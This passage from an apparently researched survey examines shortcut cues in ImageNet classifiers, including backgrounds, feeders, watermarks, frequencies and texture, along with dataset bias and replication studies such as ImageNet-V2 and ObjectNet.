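| ImageNet | 82.4% | 82.2% | 83.4% | 82.1% | 77.2% | 82.4% |
| ImageNet-A | 10.4% | 30.0% | 25.6% | 60.9% | 64.6% | 65.9% |
| ObjectNet | 25.7% | 39.3% | 37.9% | 60.7% | 59.4% | 64.0% |
| Hard ImageNet | 81.3% | 76.4% | 81.3% | 74.4% | 57.3% | 73.1% |

Cropping alone helps ConvNeXt greatly on the two sets with unusual pictures and hurts it on Hard ImageNet. The combined method keeps most of the gains and avoids nearly all the losses. Some of the losses from cropping occur because the detector sometimes picks the wrong object. Janouskova and colleagues found that better bounding boxes improved the combined results on Hard ImageNet.

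Some of the gains have causes other than better handling of context. The researchers note that combining any two predictions usually helps a little. Cropping also enlarges the object. Cropping to the middle of each picture, without looking for an object, raised ConvNeXt's accuracy on ObjectNet from 25.7% to 37.5%, about as much as the combined method did. On ImageNet-A, however, the same crop added only 3 points, against 15 for the combined method, so finding the object mattered there.

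The value of context also depends on the subject. Backgrounds can help identify fungi, which grow in particular places. On a set of fungus photographs, a classifier fine-tuned on crops scored 45.0%, compared with 47.6% for one using whole pictures and 48.2% for the two combined. On Spawrious, a set of computer-generated dog images whose backgrounds change between training and testing, the whole-picture classifier scored 37.9% and the crop classifier 94.3%. The combined method scored 83.0%, because it relies only on classifier confidence, and a classifier that has learned a false link between a breed and a background can be confidently wrong.

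## Shortcuts found in trained models and unaltered photographs

ImageNet-9 was built to test whether classifiers rely on backgrounds. Other studies start from a trained classifier and search for whatever cues it uses. The cues found this way include backgrounds, bird feeders, watermarks and fine patterns that people hardly notice. Some of these studies confirm a cue with unedited photographs, which avoids the rough edges and black rectangles that make edited pictures hard to interpret.

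### From a feature in the network to a photograph

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, searched all 1,000 ImageNet classes for spurious features. They call such a feature harmful if it can make a classifier predict the class when the object is absent. For example, a bird feeder is a harmful feature if a classifier outputs "hummingbird" for a feeder with no bird, but not if it only makes the classifier a little more confident when a hummingbird is present.

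The next-to-last layer of their network turns a picture x into 2,048 numbers, and the score of a class is a weighted sum of these. The researchers regrouped the sum as

f(x) = c + α₁(x) + α₂(x) + …

where c is the same for every picture and each α is the contribution of one component. They then went through five steps.

1. For each class, they ran a principal component analysis on the training pictures, which finds the directions in which the weighted numbers vary most. A component often matches a subgroup of the pictures, such as hummingbirds at feeders.
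2. For each of the 128 components with the most variance, they started from a plain grey image and changed it, within a limit, to make α as large as possible. They kept the ten components whose images the network assigned to the class most confidently.
3. A researcher looked at each generated image and at the five training pictures with the highest α, along with heat maps of the regions responsible. The component counted as spurious if the image mainly showed something other than the object, all five pictures contained that thing, and the heat maps mostly missed the object.
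4. A second person checked the marked components and removed any they disagreed with.
5. For some of the features, the researchers searched OpenImages, a collection of 9 million photographs, for pictures with a high α. They kept those that did not show the object but that four different classifiers all assigned to the class.

The network in the first steps was trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to its input. With an ordinary network, the second step would produce meaningless noise.

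The first person marked 337 components in about 13 hours. After the check, 322 remained, across 233 classes. A feeder is visible in 15% of the training pictures for "hummingbird", and part of one in another 15%. All four classifiers labeled feeders without hummingbirds as "hummingbird", including some with bees on them, although "bee" is also an ImageNet class. They also labeled graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026), which maps how concepts inside a network relate to each other, found the same cues for hummingbirds and freight cars in a vision transformer.

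The feeder problem does not show up in the validation score, because the pictures labelled "hummingbird" nearly always show a hummingbird. Other cues do lower accuracy. For example, jets of water appear in pictures of both fireboats and fountains but are more common with fireboats, so classifiers label many fountains as fireboats.

### Scoring models on the cue alone

Neuhaus and colleagues turned 100 of the features into a test set, Spurious ImageNet, with 75 photographs for each. A model's score is the probability that it assigns higher confidence to a picture of the class than to one with only the spurious feature. A perfect score is 1, and chance is 0.5.

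| Model | Training pictures | ImageNet accuracy | Spurious ImageNet score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 used in the search | ImageNet | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet | 81.1% | 0.850 |
| ConvNeXt-L | Full ImageNet, then ImageNet | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | Full ImageNet, then ImageNet | 86.0% | 0.917 |

A score of 0.803 means that ConvNeXt-L ranks the picture without the object above the one with it in about one comparison in five. A photograph entered the set only if it misled at least two of the four classifiers. The set can therefore be used to compare models on empty feeders that have already misled some classifiers, but not to estimate how often an empty feeder misleads a classifier. One of the four was a smaller ConvNeXt, which may have put ConvNeXt-L at a disadvantage against ViT-B.

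Multimodal language models have related weaknesses. *SpurLens* (2025) covers the same 100 classes and measures how much less often a model recognises an object when a given cue is absent. For tench, the fish that anglers often hold up in ImageNet's pictures, Llama 3.2's largest gap was 22 points, when reeds were absent, and GPT-4o-mini's largest was 5 points. These figures are probably too high, because each is the largest gap among up to 32 candidate cues, and some gaps would be large by chance. Both models are also old now.

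### Fifteen classes with strong cues

In an earlier search, *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) asked people which of the five internal features that contributed most to each class were spurious, then tested those features by adding noise to the regions where they appeared. Noise on the fingers in "band aid" pictures lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy by 42 points, and noise on the other keys in "space bar" pictures lowered it by 46.

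People judged all five features to be spurious for 15 classes: dog sled, howler monkey, seat belt, ski, sunglasses, swimming cap, balance beam, horizontal bar, patio, puck, miniskirt, space bar, volleyball, baseball player and snorkel. In *Hard ImageNet*, Moayeri, Singla and Feizi (2022) had crowd workers outline the objects in these classes. The researchers then hid the object by greying out the outlined area, greying out its whole bounding box, or covering the box with neighbouring background.

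DeiT, a small vision transformer trained on ImageNet, still chose the original label from 1,000 options more than half the time, however the object was hidden. That was several times the rate for a comparison set of 20 classes more typical of ImageNet. The next table shows the results after retraining the last layer of each network to choose among only the 15 classes, where random guessing would be right about 7% of the time.

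| Network | Object visible | Outline grey | Box grey | Box covered with background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT | 96.8% | 84.2% | 80.5% | 81.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.3% | 75.9% | 69.4% | 67.4% |

These figures show that the surroundings are enough to guess the label. A person could often do this too, although Moayeri and colleagues did not test people. Someone shown a keyboard with a grey strip at the bottom, and given only these 15 names to choose from, would say "space bar". Their noise experiment is better evidence that models neglect the object, because it leaves the object in the picture. In many of the tests, noise on the background lowered accuracy more than an equal amount of noise on the object did.

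Objects in these classes are smaller and less central than in the comparison set, which fits the results of Fatima and colleagues on object size and position. The standard crop to a central square before testing sometimes removes the object entirely, so the network has only context from which to predict the label.

Size does not explain every case. Howler monkeys and baseball players are fairly large and central, but the monkeys usually sit among dense leaves and the players stand on a distinctive field of grass and dirt. *UNBOX* (2026), which examines classifiers without access to their training data or internal workings, likewise found that signs of outdoor sport mattered more for a "baseball player" class than anything specific to baseball.

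### Watermarks on cartons

Many training photographs in the class "carton" have Chinese writing across the middle, naming a carton factory or a contact there. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found that a ResNet-50 relied on this writing. They made a test set, ImageNet-W, by placing a faint Chinese watermark on every validation photograph. The watermark meant "shortcut", so the network was not responding to the names of particular factories.

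| Model | Usual accuracy | Change with watermark | Change on real cartons |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | −26.7 | +40 |
| ResNet-50 trained with CutMix | 78.5% | −14.8 | +22 |
| ResNet-50 trained on pictures with altered textures | 60.1% | −17.3 | +52 |
| ViT-L | 79.6% | −6.2 | +34 |
| CLIP, trained on LAION-400M | 72.7% | −4.9 | +12 |

Across all the models tested, the watermark lowered accuracy by 10.7 points on average and raised accuracy on real cartons by 26.7 points. The gain on cartons is the clearer sign of a shortcut, since writing across a picture should not make a box easier to recognise. The validation set has only 50 pictures of cartons, though, so CLIP's gain of 12 points amounts to six pictures.

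ResNet-50's average confidence in "carton" rose by only 7.6 points while its accuracy fell by 26.7, so most of the correct answers it lost probably went to other classes. Models may have learned watermark shortcuts for some of those classes too. In *Mark My Words*, Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023) added random Chinese characters to 998 ImageNet pictures and measured how reliably each class's score distinguished marked from unmarked pictures in 20 networks. The scores for "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe" also responded strongly. When the added characters were Latin letters, the most responsive classes were things that normally carry text, such as "web site" and "book jacket".

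In GoogLeNet, an older network, Bykov and colleagues found that 285 of the 1,000 class scores were sensitive to Chinese writing. They counted a score as sensitive if it consistently rose or fell, even if the class never became the network's answer, so 285 is not a count of classes with a harmful shortcut.

Li and colleagues suspect that the shortcut comes from the web, where factories use watermarked photographs to advertise cartons. Factories also sell monitors, brooms, aprons and safes, which fits this explanation. ImageNet's builders searched in Chinese among other languages, which may have brought in more such pictures, but nobody has traced the watermarked photographs to particular queries. Photographs of cartons in LAION have watermarks too, so the cue does not depend on ImageNet's crowd workers.

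None of the validation cartons has a watermark, probably because the validation photographs came almost entirely from Flickr, where people rarely advertise packaging. ResNet-50 recognises only 48% of these cartons, so in this case relying on the watermark as a shortcut does lower the validation score.

### Influential patches in vision transformers

Many searches for shortcuts use heat maps, which colour the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to the classifier. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, point out that some heat-map methods give plausible results even for networks with random weights. They measured influence directly instead. A vision transformer divides a picture into patches, 196 in this case, and can process the picture with some of them missing. The researchers removed one patch at a time and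 recorded

Δₖ = confidence with all patches − confidence without patch k

where confidence is the probability the model gives to the correct class. They then divided the largest Δ outside the object's bounding box by the largest Δ inside it. If the ratio is above 1, the most influential patch is outside the box.

They compared three transformers with the same architecture on 26,317 validation pictures that all three classified correctly. The average ratio was 0.64 for a supervised model, 0.68 for one trained by reconstructing hidden parts of pictures (MAE), and 0.35 for one trained to give matching outputs for different views of a picture (DINO). The training method therefore affected how much the models relied on the surroundings.

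In the supervised model, the ratio was highest for "space bar" (5.0), "puck" (3.8) and "ping-pong ball" (3.4), and these three classes also had the highest ratios in the other two models. "Balance beam", "volleyball" and "miniskirt", all Hard ImageNet classes, were among the top ten in at least one model, as was "pickelhaube", the helmet that networks rarely recognised without the soldier. The method also picked out watermarks in individual pictures.

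A high ratio does not always mean a shortcut. Kang and colleagues looked through several hundred high-scoring pictures and found that some of the boxes were wrong. In one "rapeseed" picture, the box covers a few plants in a field full of them, so the rest of the crop counts as surroundings. Small boxes also leave more patches outside, which makes it more likely that at least one has a large Δ by chance. The method can also miss shortcuts. If a lawn fills fifty patches, removing one leaves plenty of grass, so each patch seems unimportant.

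### Frequency shortcuts

A picture is a sum of striped patterns, called frequencies, that range from broad to very fine and run in different directions. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, searched for small sets of frequencies that are enough for a network to recognise a class. They divided the frequencies into blocks, tried many random selections of 60% of the blocks, and kept the selections with which the network did best. They did this six times, with smaller blocks each time, which left about 5% of the frequencies (0.6⁶ ≈ 0.047).

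Wang and colleagues say a class has a frequency shortcut if a network still recognises most pictures of it after this filtering. Only "window screen" passed their strictest threshold, 90%. ResNet-18 recognised 66% of the complete photographs of window screens and 94% of the filtered ones. The filter may have removed content that interfered with recognition, or it may make pictures of every class resemble a mesh. The figures do not rule out the second explanation, because they cover only pictures of window screens.

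Most of these frequency sets correspond to textures. They are often not shortcuts as defined here, because the texture is part of the object, as mesh is part of a window screen. Relying on them can still cause errors on other kinds of images. Networks did better on classes with frequency shortcuts than on other classes when the test photographs were noisy or blurred but kept their textures, and worse when the test images showed paintings, cartoons and toys.

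A model can rely on such frequencies and still learn other things. CCT, a compact transformer, had the most frequency shortcuts of the four models tested. Yet it matched ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet, at about 80%, and beat it by 58% to 49% on artificially corrupted pictures.

### The dispute over texture

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) popularized the idea that networks rely more on texture than on shape. The researchers made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 96% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22% of ResNet-50's. Training ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet with the textures of random paintings in place of the original ones raised its share to 81%.

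Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, traced much of this preference for texture to random cropping, a routine training step that often cuts through an object's outline. Cropping less and adding blur, noise and colour changes raised the share of ResNet-50's answers that matched shape from 20% to 62%, but lowered its ImageNet accuracy from 76.6% to 71.1%. A training method that produces high ImageNet accuracy can therefore also encourage a model to rely on texture.

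Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, criticise the original test. The texture covered the background as well as the object, so the images contained more texture than shape. The texture also included colours and pieces of outline, a flaw that *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) also illustrates. People answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

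Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time instead. They cut pictures into 9 or 36 squares and shuffled the squares to disrupt shape, or smoothed away fine detail to weaken texture. The table shows what share of the original accuracy each network and the group of 20 people retained.

| | 9 squares shuffled | 36 squares shuffled | Texture smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% |
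| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% |
| CLIP | 96% | 76% | 95% |

They conclude that older networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning the form of an object's parts. But the comparison between the columns is uneven, because by the researchers' own measurements, smoothing left about half of the texture, while shuffling 36 squares left less than a fifth of the shape. Comparing rows avoids this problem. Smoothing reduced the basic ResNet-50's accuracy by a fifth and people's hardly at all, so the network depends on texture more than people do, even if texture is not its main cue.

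The two tests also measure different things. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) explains that pictures with conflicting shape and texture show which cue a model favors, but not how much it relies on each in ordinary recognition. Everyday photographs rarely contain conflicts such as a cat with elephant skin, so which cue the model favors matters little for them.

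### Who decides that a cue is spurious

Every count of spurious features depends on human judgment. Singla and Feizi's approach, extended to all of ImageNet, found 630 spurious features in 357 classes, about twice as many as Neuhaus and colleagues found with stricter rules, but it missed the bird feeder. Janouskova and colleagues object to the term "spurious" because researchers often apply it to any frequent pairing of object and background, including pairings that help recognition.

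A space bar is a blank strip of plastic, identifiable by its place below the other keys, so a network that uses those keys is doing what a person would do. The hummingbird case is easier to judge, because a feeder with no bird on it is plainly not a hummingbird. Photographs without the object are therefore more convincing evidence of a shortcut than a ranking of patches or a heat map.

### Dataset or training method

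Neuhaus and colleagues attribute these cues to the training set because networks of different designs shared them. This shows that the cues are present in the pictures, but not that every training method would pick them up, since most of those networks learned from the same labels in much the same way. DINO's low ratio, the effect of CutMix on watermarks and the modern ResNet-50's better results on shuffled pictures suggest that training changes how strongly a network relies on a cue. Changing the method can also increase reliance on another cue. Training on altered textures, which was meant to make networks use shape, left ResNet-50 more dependent on watermarks to recognize cartons.

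ImageNet's class list probably also contributes. "Bird feeder" is not among the 1,000 classes, so no training picture is labeled as a feeder rather than something else. Full ImageNet does have that class, and models pretrained on full ImageNet relied less on spurious features, but they also saw about ten times as many pictures, which could have helped in other ways. Giving the cue its own class is not always enough, since full ImageNet has a class for flags and "flagpole" remained strongly affected.

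The problem with space bars and keyboards comes more clearly from ImageNet's design. Kang and colleagues show nearly identical photographs, some labelled "space bar" and others "typewriter keyboard". Each picture has only one label, so a network cannot get both sets right by recognising objects better. None of these studies compares the pictures that crowd workers accepted with those they rejected, so it is unknown whether the workers' votes strengthened any of these cues.

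### How much of the score depends on these cues

A network can contain a cue without needing it for its score. Neuhaus and colleagues provide a rough test of this with SpuFix, a correction that requires no retraining. It subtracts the contribution of each spurious component from the score of its class whenever that contribution is positive:

f_new(x) = f(x) − Σ max(αⱼ(x), 0)

where the sum runs over the components that people marked as spurious. For the ResNet-50 used in the search, this raised the Spurious ImageNet score from 0.630 to 0.763 and lowered ImageNet accuracy by only 0.6 points, from 57.4% to 56.8%. These particular cues therefore added little to its score. ConvNeXt-L lost no accuracy at all, but its Spurious ImageNet score rose only from 0.803 to 0.819, so most of its reliance on the cues probably remained and the unchanged accuracy says little.

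The correction covers only the 322 features that people found, and it leaves general links between objects and scenes in place. Part of the 0.6 points that the ResNet-50 lost did not reflect real recognition, because cropping had already removed the balance beam or puck from some of the pictures it no longer got right.

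## Tests on newly collected photographs

Researchers can also test how ImageNet's construction affects models' scores by collecting new photographs of the same classes in a different way and measuring how much accuracy changes. It is hard to attribute the change to one cause, because a new collection usually differs from the old one in several ways at once, such as its source, its period, who chose the pictures and where they were taken.

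### Guessing which dataset a picture came from

Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, took 1,000 pictures from each of twelve datasets, including ImageNet, and trained a simple classifier to name the dataset each picture came from. It was right 39% of the time, against 8% for guessing. Some of the datasets contain mainly city scenes and others mainly single objects, which would make the task easier, so they repeated the test using only cropped cars from five datasets. The classifier still got 61% right, against 20% for guessing. The most distinctive cars were racing cars in ImageNet and cars seen from the side in Caltech-101, another of the datasets.

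They suggested four causes. Selection bias comes from the kinds of pictures that dataset builders look for, and capture bias from photographers' habits, such as standing beside a car to photograph it. Label bias arises because people draw the line between categories in different places. Negative set bias comes from the pictures used to represent everything other than the object. A classifier may confuse cars with things that were missing from its "not a car" pictures. ImageNet has this problem with hummingbirds because it has no "bird feeder" class.

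Torralba and Efros also trained classifiers on one dataset and tested them on the others. They measured average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks pictures with the object above those without it. A car classifier trained on ImageNet scored 57.4% on ImageNet and an average of 34.4% on five other datasets. But a person classifier trained the same way scored 20.7% on ImageNet and 33.9% on the others, because two of those datasets contain very easy pictures. The score on a new dataset therefore depends on both how hard its pictures are and how well the classifier generalises, and the same ambiguity affects every test below.

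Datasets have grown much larger since 2011, but networks can still tell them apart. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained a modern network on a million pictures from each of three datasets, then tested whether it could identify which dataset new pictures came from. With full ImageNet, YFCC (100 million Flickr pictures) and CC (12 million captioned pictures from the web), it was right 92.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing, even though full ImageNet also contains many Flickr pictures. With YFCC, CC and DataComp (a billion captioned web pictures), it was right 84.7% of the time. Twenty volunteers, who could browse the training pictures for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%.

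This difference between people and networks suggests that the networks use something people don't see. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that it is mostly the picture's original size. Datasets store pictures at different resolutions, and shrinking them all to a standard size leaves faint traces that depend on the original size. The researchers gave 1,000 computer-generated textures that showed no objects to networks trained to name the dataset a picture came from. The textures measured 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, and the networks assigned 75% to 83% of them to DataComp. When the researchers disturbed the traces in the datasets' pictures by shrinking each one further and then enlarging it, the networks' accuracy fell from about 85% to about 70%.

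Saleknia and Sabokrou then tried to measure differences in content alone. They described each picture using DINOv2, a model trained without labels, and sorted the descriptions into three groups without using the dataset names. The groups matched the three datasets for only 47% of the pictures.

That figure probably understates the differences in content. Automatic grouping follows whatever varies most, such as people versus landscapes, and those groups may not match the datasets even if their content differs. When the researchers trained a simple classifier on the same descriptions, labelled by dataset, it reached 66.9%. Zeng, Yin and Liu got a similar result from captions alone in *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*. They used a model to caption each picture, then trained a text classifier that identified the correct dataset from 64% of short captions and 66% of long ones.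 Captions are unlikely to carry traces of resizing. YFCC had more outdoor scenes with people, and DataComp had more digital graphics.

These datasets therefore differ in content, though less than an accuracy of 85% suggests. Neither of the two later studies included ImageNet, so it is unclear how much of the 92.7% reflects content. Being able to identify a dataset also doesn't show that its differences do any harm. To find out whether they do, researchers need to test ImageNet classifiers on new pictures of ImageNet's classes.

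### ImageNet-V2

LAIONet differs from ImageNet in source, period and selection method all at once. Recht and colleagues instead tried to keep everything the same when they built ImageNet-V2. They used similar queries to search Flickr for photographs uploaded at about the same time as ImageNet's. They then repeated the crowd workers' task with similar image grids and instructions, and had at least ten workers judge each grid.

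The grids also included some of ImageNet's validation photographs, so the researchers could measure how often the new workers selected them. For the main version of ImageNet-V2, the researchers chose ten new photographs per class so that the distribution of selection frequencies matched that of the class's validation photographs. They also removed mislabelled photographs by hand.

Every model they tested did worse on the new photographs. The table shows six of them, with their ranks among all the models.

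| Model | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | Fall in points | Rank on ImageNet | Rank on ImageNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 | 1 | 3 |
| NASNet | 82.5% | 72.2% | 10.3 | 4 | 1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 | 21 | 21 |
| DenseNet-161 | 77.1% | 65.3% | 11.8 | 30 | 30 |
| VGG-19 | 74.2% | 61.9% | 12.3 | 43 | 44 |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 | 64 | 64 |

The ranking hardly changed, and a straight line fits the results well:

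new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

Each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with 1.11 points on ImageNet-V2. This is evidence against the common worry that later models had adapted to the particular validation photographs researchers use to tune them, since their gains should then have been smaller on new photographs. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot rule out a kind of overfitting that raised every model's score by the same amount.

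"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" suggests that the new photographs are harder to classify, and the paper's other two versions of ImageNet-V2 support this. The researchers drew all three versions from the same candidates and checked the pictures in each, but the versions differ in how often workers had selected the pictures as examples of their class.

| Version | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy from ImageNet |
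|---|---|---|
| Matched to ImageNet | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 for every picture | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Ten most popular pictures per class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

Changing only the selection rule moved accuracy by 14 points, about the same as the gap between the weakest and strongest convolutional networks developed after AlexNet. Of all the tests with new photographs, this one best isolates a single construction choice, and it shows that the score depends heavily on how strict the vote was. It doesn't show why pictures with fewer votes are harder. They may have smaller objects, odder poses or less typical backgrounds, and the vote doesn't separate these factors.

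### Why the ranking can stay the same

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how a harder test can leave the ranking intact. Each classifier has a skill s, and each picture has a difficulty drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The chance of a correct answer depends on skill minus difficulty, which gives

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. If μ rises, every classifier's accuracy falls but their order stays the same.

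The curve is steepest at 50%, so the same increase in difficulty lowers a weaker classifier's score by more points. Suppose two classifiers score 60% and 80%, and harder pictures lower the number inside Φ by 0.35 for both. Their scores fall to 46% and 69%, drops of 14 and 11 points.

The real results are similar. When converted back to this scale, the accuracies in the table fall by 0.31 for AlexNet, 0.34 for ResNet-152 and 0.36 for PNASNet. The better models lose no less than the weaker ones on this scale, so their smaller falls in accuracy may only reflect the shape of the curve. Recht and colleagues instead interpret those smaller falls as a sign that robustness improves with accuracy.

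### How matching on votes went wrong

The new pictures were harder even though the researchers had matched the selection frequencies. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found that much of the difference came from the matching itself. Ten votes give only a rough estimate of how often workers in general would select a picture, and the estimate errs in different directions for the two collections.

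As an invented example, suppose every picture is either clear, meaning 90% of all workers would select it, or doubtful, meaning 60% would. Clear pictures make up 80% of ImageNet, because its builders had already filtered it by vote, but only 20% of the unfiltered candidates from Flickr. Ten workers judge 1,000 pictures from each collection. A clear picture has a 19.4% chance of getting exactly eight votes, and a doubtful one a 12.1% chance.

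| Pictures with exactly eight votes | Clear | Doubtful | Share of all workers who would select them |
|---|---|---|---|
| From ImageNet | 155 | 24 | 86% |
| From Flickr | 39 | 97 | 69% |

Both groups have a measured selection frequency of 80%, so matching treats them as equally good. But most of the Flickr pictures with eight votes are doubtful ones that got more votes than expected by chance, while most of the ImageNet pictures are clear ones that got slightly fewer. If a classifier is right on 80% of clear pictures and 50% of doubtful ones, its accuracy will be 76% on the ImageNet group and 59% on the Flickr group.

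Engstrom and colleagues derive a general formula for a simplified case. They assume that the true selection frequencies follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, with parameters α and β for Flickr and α + 1 and β for ImageNet. If n workers judge each picture, the distribution of true frequencies in the matched set is

n/(n + α + β) × ImageNet's + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × Flickr's

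With α = β = 2 and ten workers, the new set is 71% ImageNet-like pictures and 29% unfiltered Flickr pictures. With 40 workers, the unfiltered share falls to 9%, but no finite number of workers reduces it to zero.

To see whether this had happened in practice, Engstrom and colleagues had 40 new workers judge every picture in ImageNet-V2 and a sample of ImageNet's validation photographs. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for ImageNet and 80.7% for ImageNet-V2. In the original measurements, ImageNet-V2 had the slightly higher average, 73% against 71%. Engstrom and colleagues paid their workers more and screened them for reliability. These changes probably explain why both figures rose, but they are less likely to explain the reversal, since workers could not tell which collection a picture came from.

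The original votes also show the bias. When the researchers repeated the matching with only five of the ten votes, which makes the estimates noisier, the drop in accuracy grew from 12 to 14 percentage points.

Finally, they estimated what accuracy on ImageNet-V2 would be if its pictures really had ImageNet's selection frequencies. They did this in three ways.

| Method | Fall in accuracy that remains |
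|---|---|
| No correction | 11.7 points |
| Treating the 40 votes as exact | 5.7 points |
| Adding a standard correction for small samples | 4.6 points |
| Modelling the noise in the votes directly | 3.6 points (± 1.5) |

By the last and most thorough method, the matching error explains 8.1 of the 11.7 points, or 69%. Even by the crudest method, it explains about half. The slope of the line also falls from 1.13 in their data to 1.01, so better models now gain about as much on the new pictures as on the old ones.

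Classifiers still get about 12 percentage points fewer right on ImageNet-V2 than on ImageNet, and the pictures they fail on are usually correctly labeled photographs from the same website. But the correction removes most of the evidence that they do worse on pictures that people find as clear as ImageNet's. Part of the gap that remains after the correction may arise because ImageNet's photographs had to satisfy two groups of workers, one around 2010 and another in the replication, while the new photographs only had to satisfy the second. If the two groups had slightly different standards, ImageNet's photographs would be clearer on average, and no one can now measure the first group's standards.

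### Do extra objects explain the drop?

Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) propose another explanation in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*. If more pictures in ImageNet-V2 show several objects, models will more often name a correct object that isn't the label and be marked wrong. Using ReaL's labels for ImageNet and their own for ImageNet-V2, they found that 16% of ImageNet pictures and 48% of ImageNet-V2 pictures had several labels.

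Researchers tested 315 models on ImageNet and ImageNet-V2. Top-1 accuracy was 6 to 14 points lower on ImageNet-V2. Multi-label accuracy was 0 to 11 points lower, with a drop of less than one point for 78 of the models. The researchers conclude that models do about as well on ImageNet-V2 as on ImageNet, or even better. Their results don't fully support this, since multi-label accuracy still fell by at least a point for about three-quarters of the models.

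The comparison also depends on two sets of labels that different people made by different rules. ReaL's labels miss extra objects in the half of the validation photographs that nobody re-examined. Labelling more objects makes a test easier because more answers count as correct. The new labels could therefore have raised scores on ImageNet-V2 even if its pictures contained no more objects than ImageNet's. A team led by Vaishaal Shankar labelled 1,000 pictures from each collection and found multiple labels for 30.0% of ImageNet's pictures and 34.4% of ImageNet-V2's.

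Tsipras and colleagues found that top-1 accuracy was about ten points lower on pictures with several objects, which allows a rough estimate of how much the extra objects could lower accuracy. If the share of such pictures is 4.4 points higher in ImageNet-V2, accuracy should fall by about 0.4 points. If it is 32 points higher, as Anzaku and colleagues' figures imply, accuracy should fall by about 3 points. The smaller estimate is more credible because the same people labelled both samples.

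These points can't simply be added to the 8.1 points that Engstrom and colleagues explain, because the two explanations could partly cover the same pictures. Workers may be less likely to select a picture in which other objects are also prominent. Both collections also contain wrong labels, which further complicate the comparison.

### ObjectNet

ImageNet-V2 still consists of pictures that people chose to take and upload. For *ObjectNet* (2019), Barbu, Mayo and colleagues instead paid crowd workers to photograph household objects in their own homes, and told them which room to use, how to turn the object and which angle to shoot from, so a hammer may be lying on a bed and a chair may be on its side. ObjectNet has 50,000 photographs in 313 classes, 113 of which overlap with ImageNet's.

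On the overlapping classes, the classifiers of the time scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet, more than three times the drop on ImageNet-V2. Much of the difference probably comes from the instructions, since photographers usually show objects upright, from a familiar side and where they belong.

In *ObjectNet Dataset: Reanalysis and Correction* (2020), Ali Borji objected that the researchers had measured this fall by having the classifiers label whole photographs of cluttered rooms, although only one object in each counted as correct. When he gave them that object alone, accuracy rose by 20 to 30 points in his own tests and was about 10 to 15 points higher than in the published results. He agreed that the classifiers still did badly.

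Isolating the object removes the clutter, but it also enlarges the object. The enlargement may account for much of the gain, since Janouskova and colleagues raised ConvNeXt's accuracy on ObjectNet by about 12 points just by cropping each picture to its middle. So part of the drop in accuracy comes from how small the objects are in the frame, not from unusual rooms or angles.

ObjectNet's photographs differ from ImageNet's in background, pose and viewpoint by design, but also in object size, clutter, camera quality and the particular objects that crowd workers own. The total fall in accuracy therefore shows how much classifiers depended on the way ImageNet's objects were presented, but not how much of the fall was due to backgrounds.

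More recent models do far better. *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?* (Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues, 2023) compiles figures in which a large CLIP model from 2021 scored 72.3% on ObjectNet and 76.2% on ImageNet. CoCa, which Google trained on both captions and labels, scored 82.7% and 86.3% in 2022. The difference of about four points is far smaller than the original 40, though it is only a rough guide because the two scores cover different sets of classes.

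Both models trained on hundreds of millions or billions of pictures from outside ImageNet, and those pictures must include far more untidy rooms and odd angles than ImageNet's. ObjectNet's original result therefore partly reflected how much a classifier can learn from ImageNet's 1.28 million photographs, rather than a lasting limit on image classifiers.

Across a wide range of models, ImageNet accuracy still predicted ObjectNet accuracy well. Richards and colleagues fitted a straight line in which each extra point on ImageNet came with 1.46 points on ObjectNet, and the line accounted for 90% of the variation. This supports the view that ImageNet scores rank models sensibly even when they overstate how well the models will do. However, the models with higher scores often had more training data, so the line doesn't show that raising a model's ImageNet score without adding data would improve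 its ObjectNet score as much.

### Animals in unusual places

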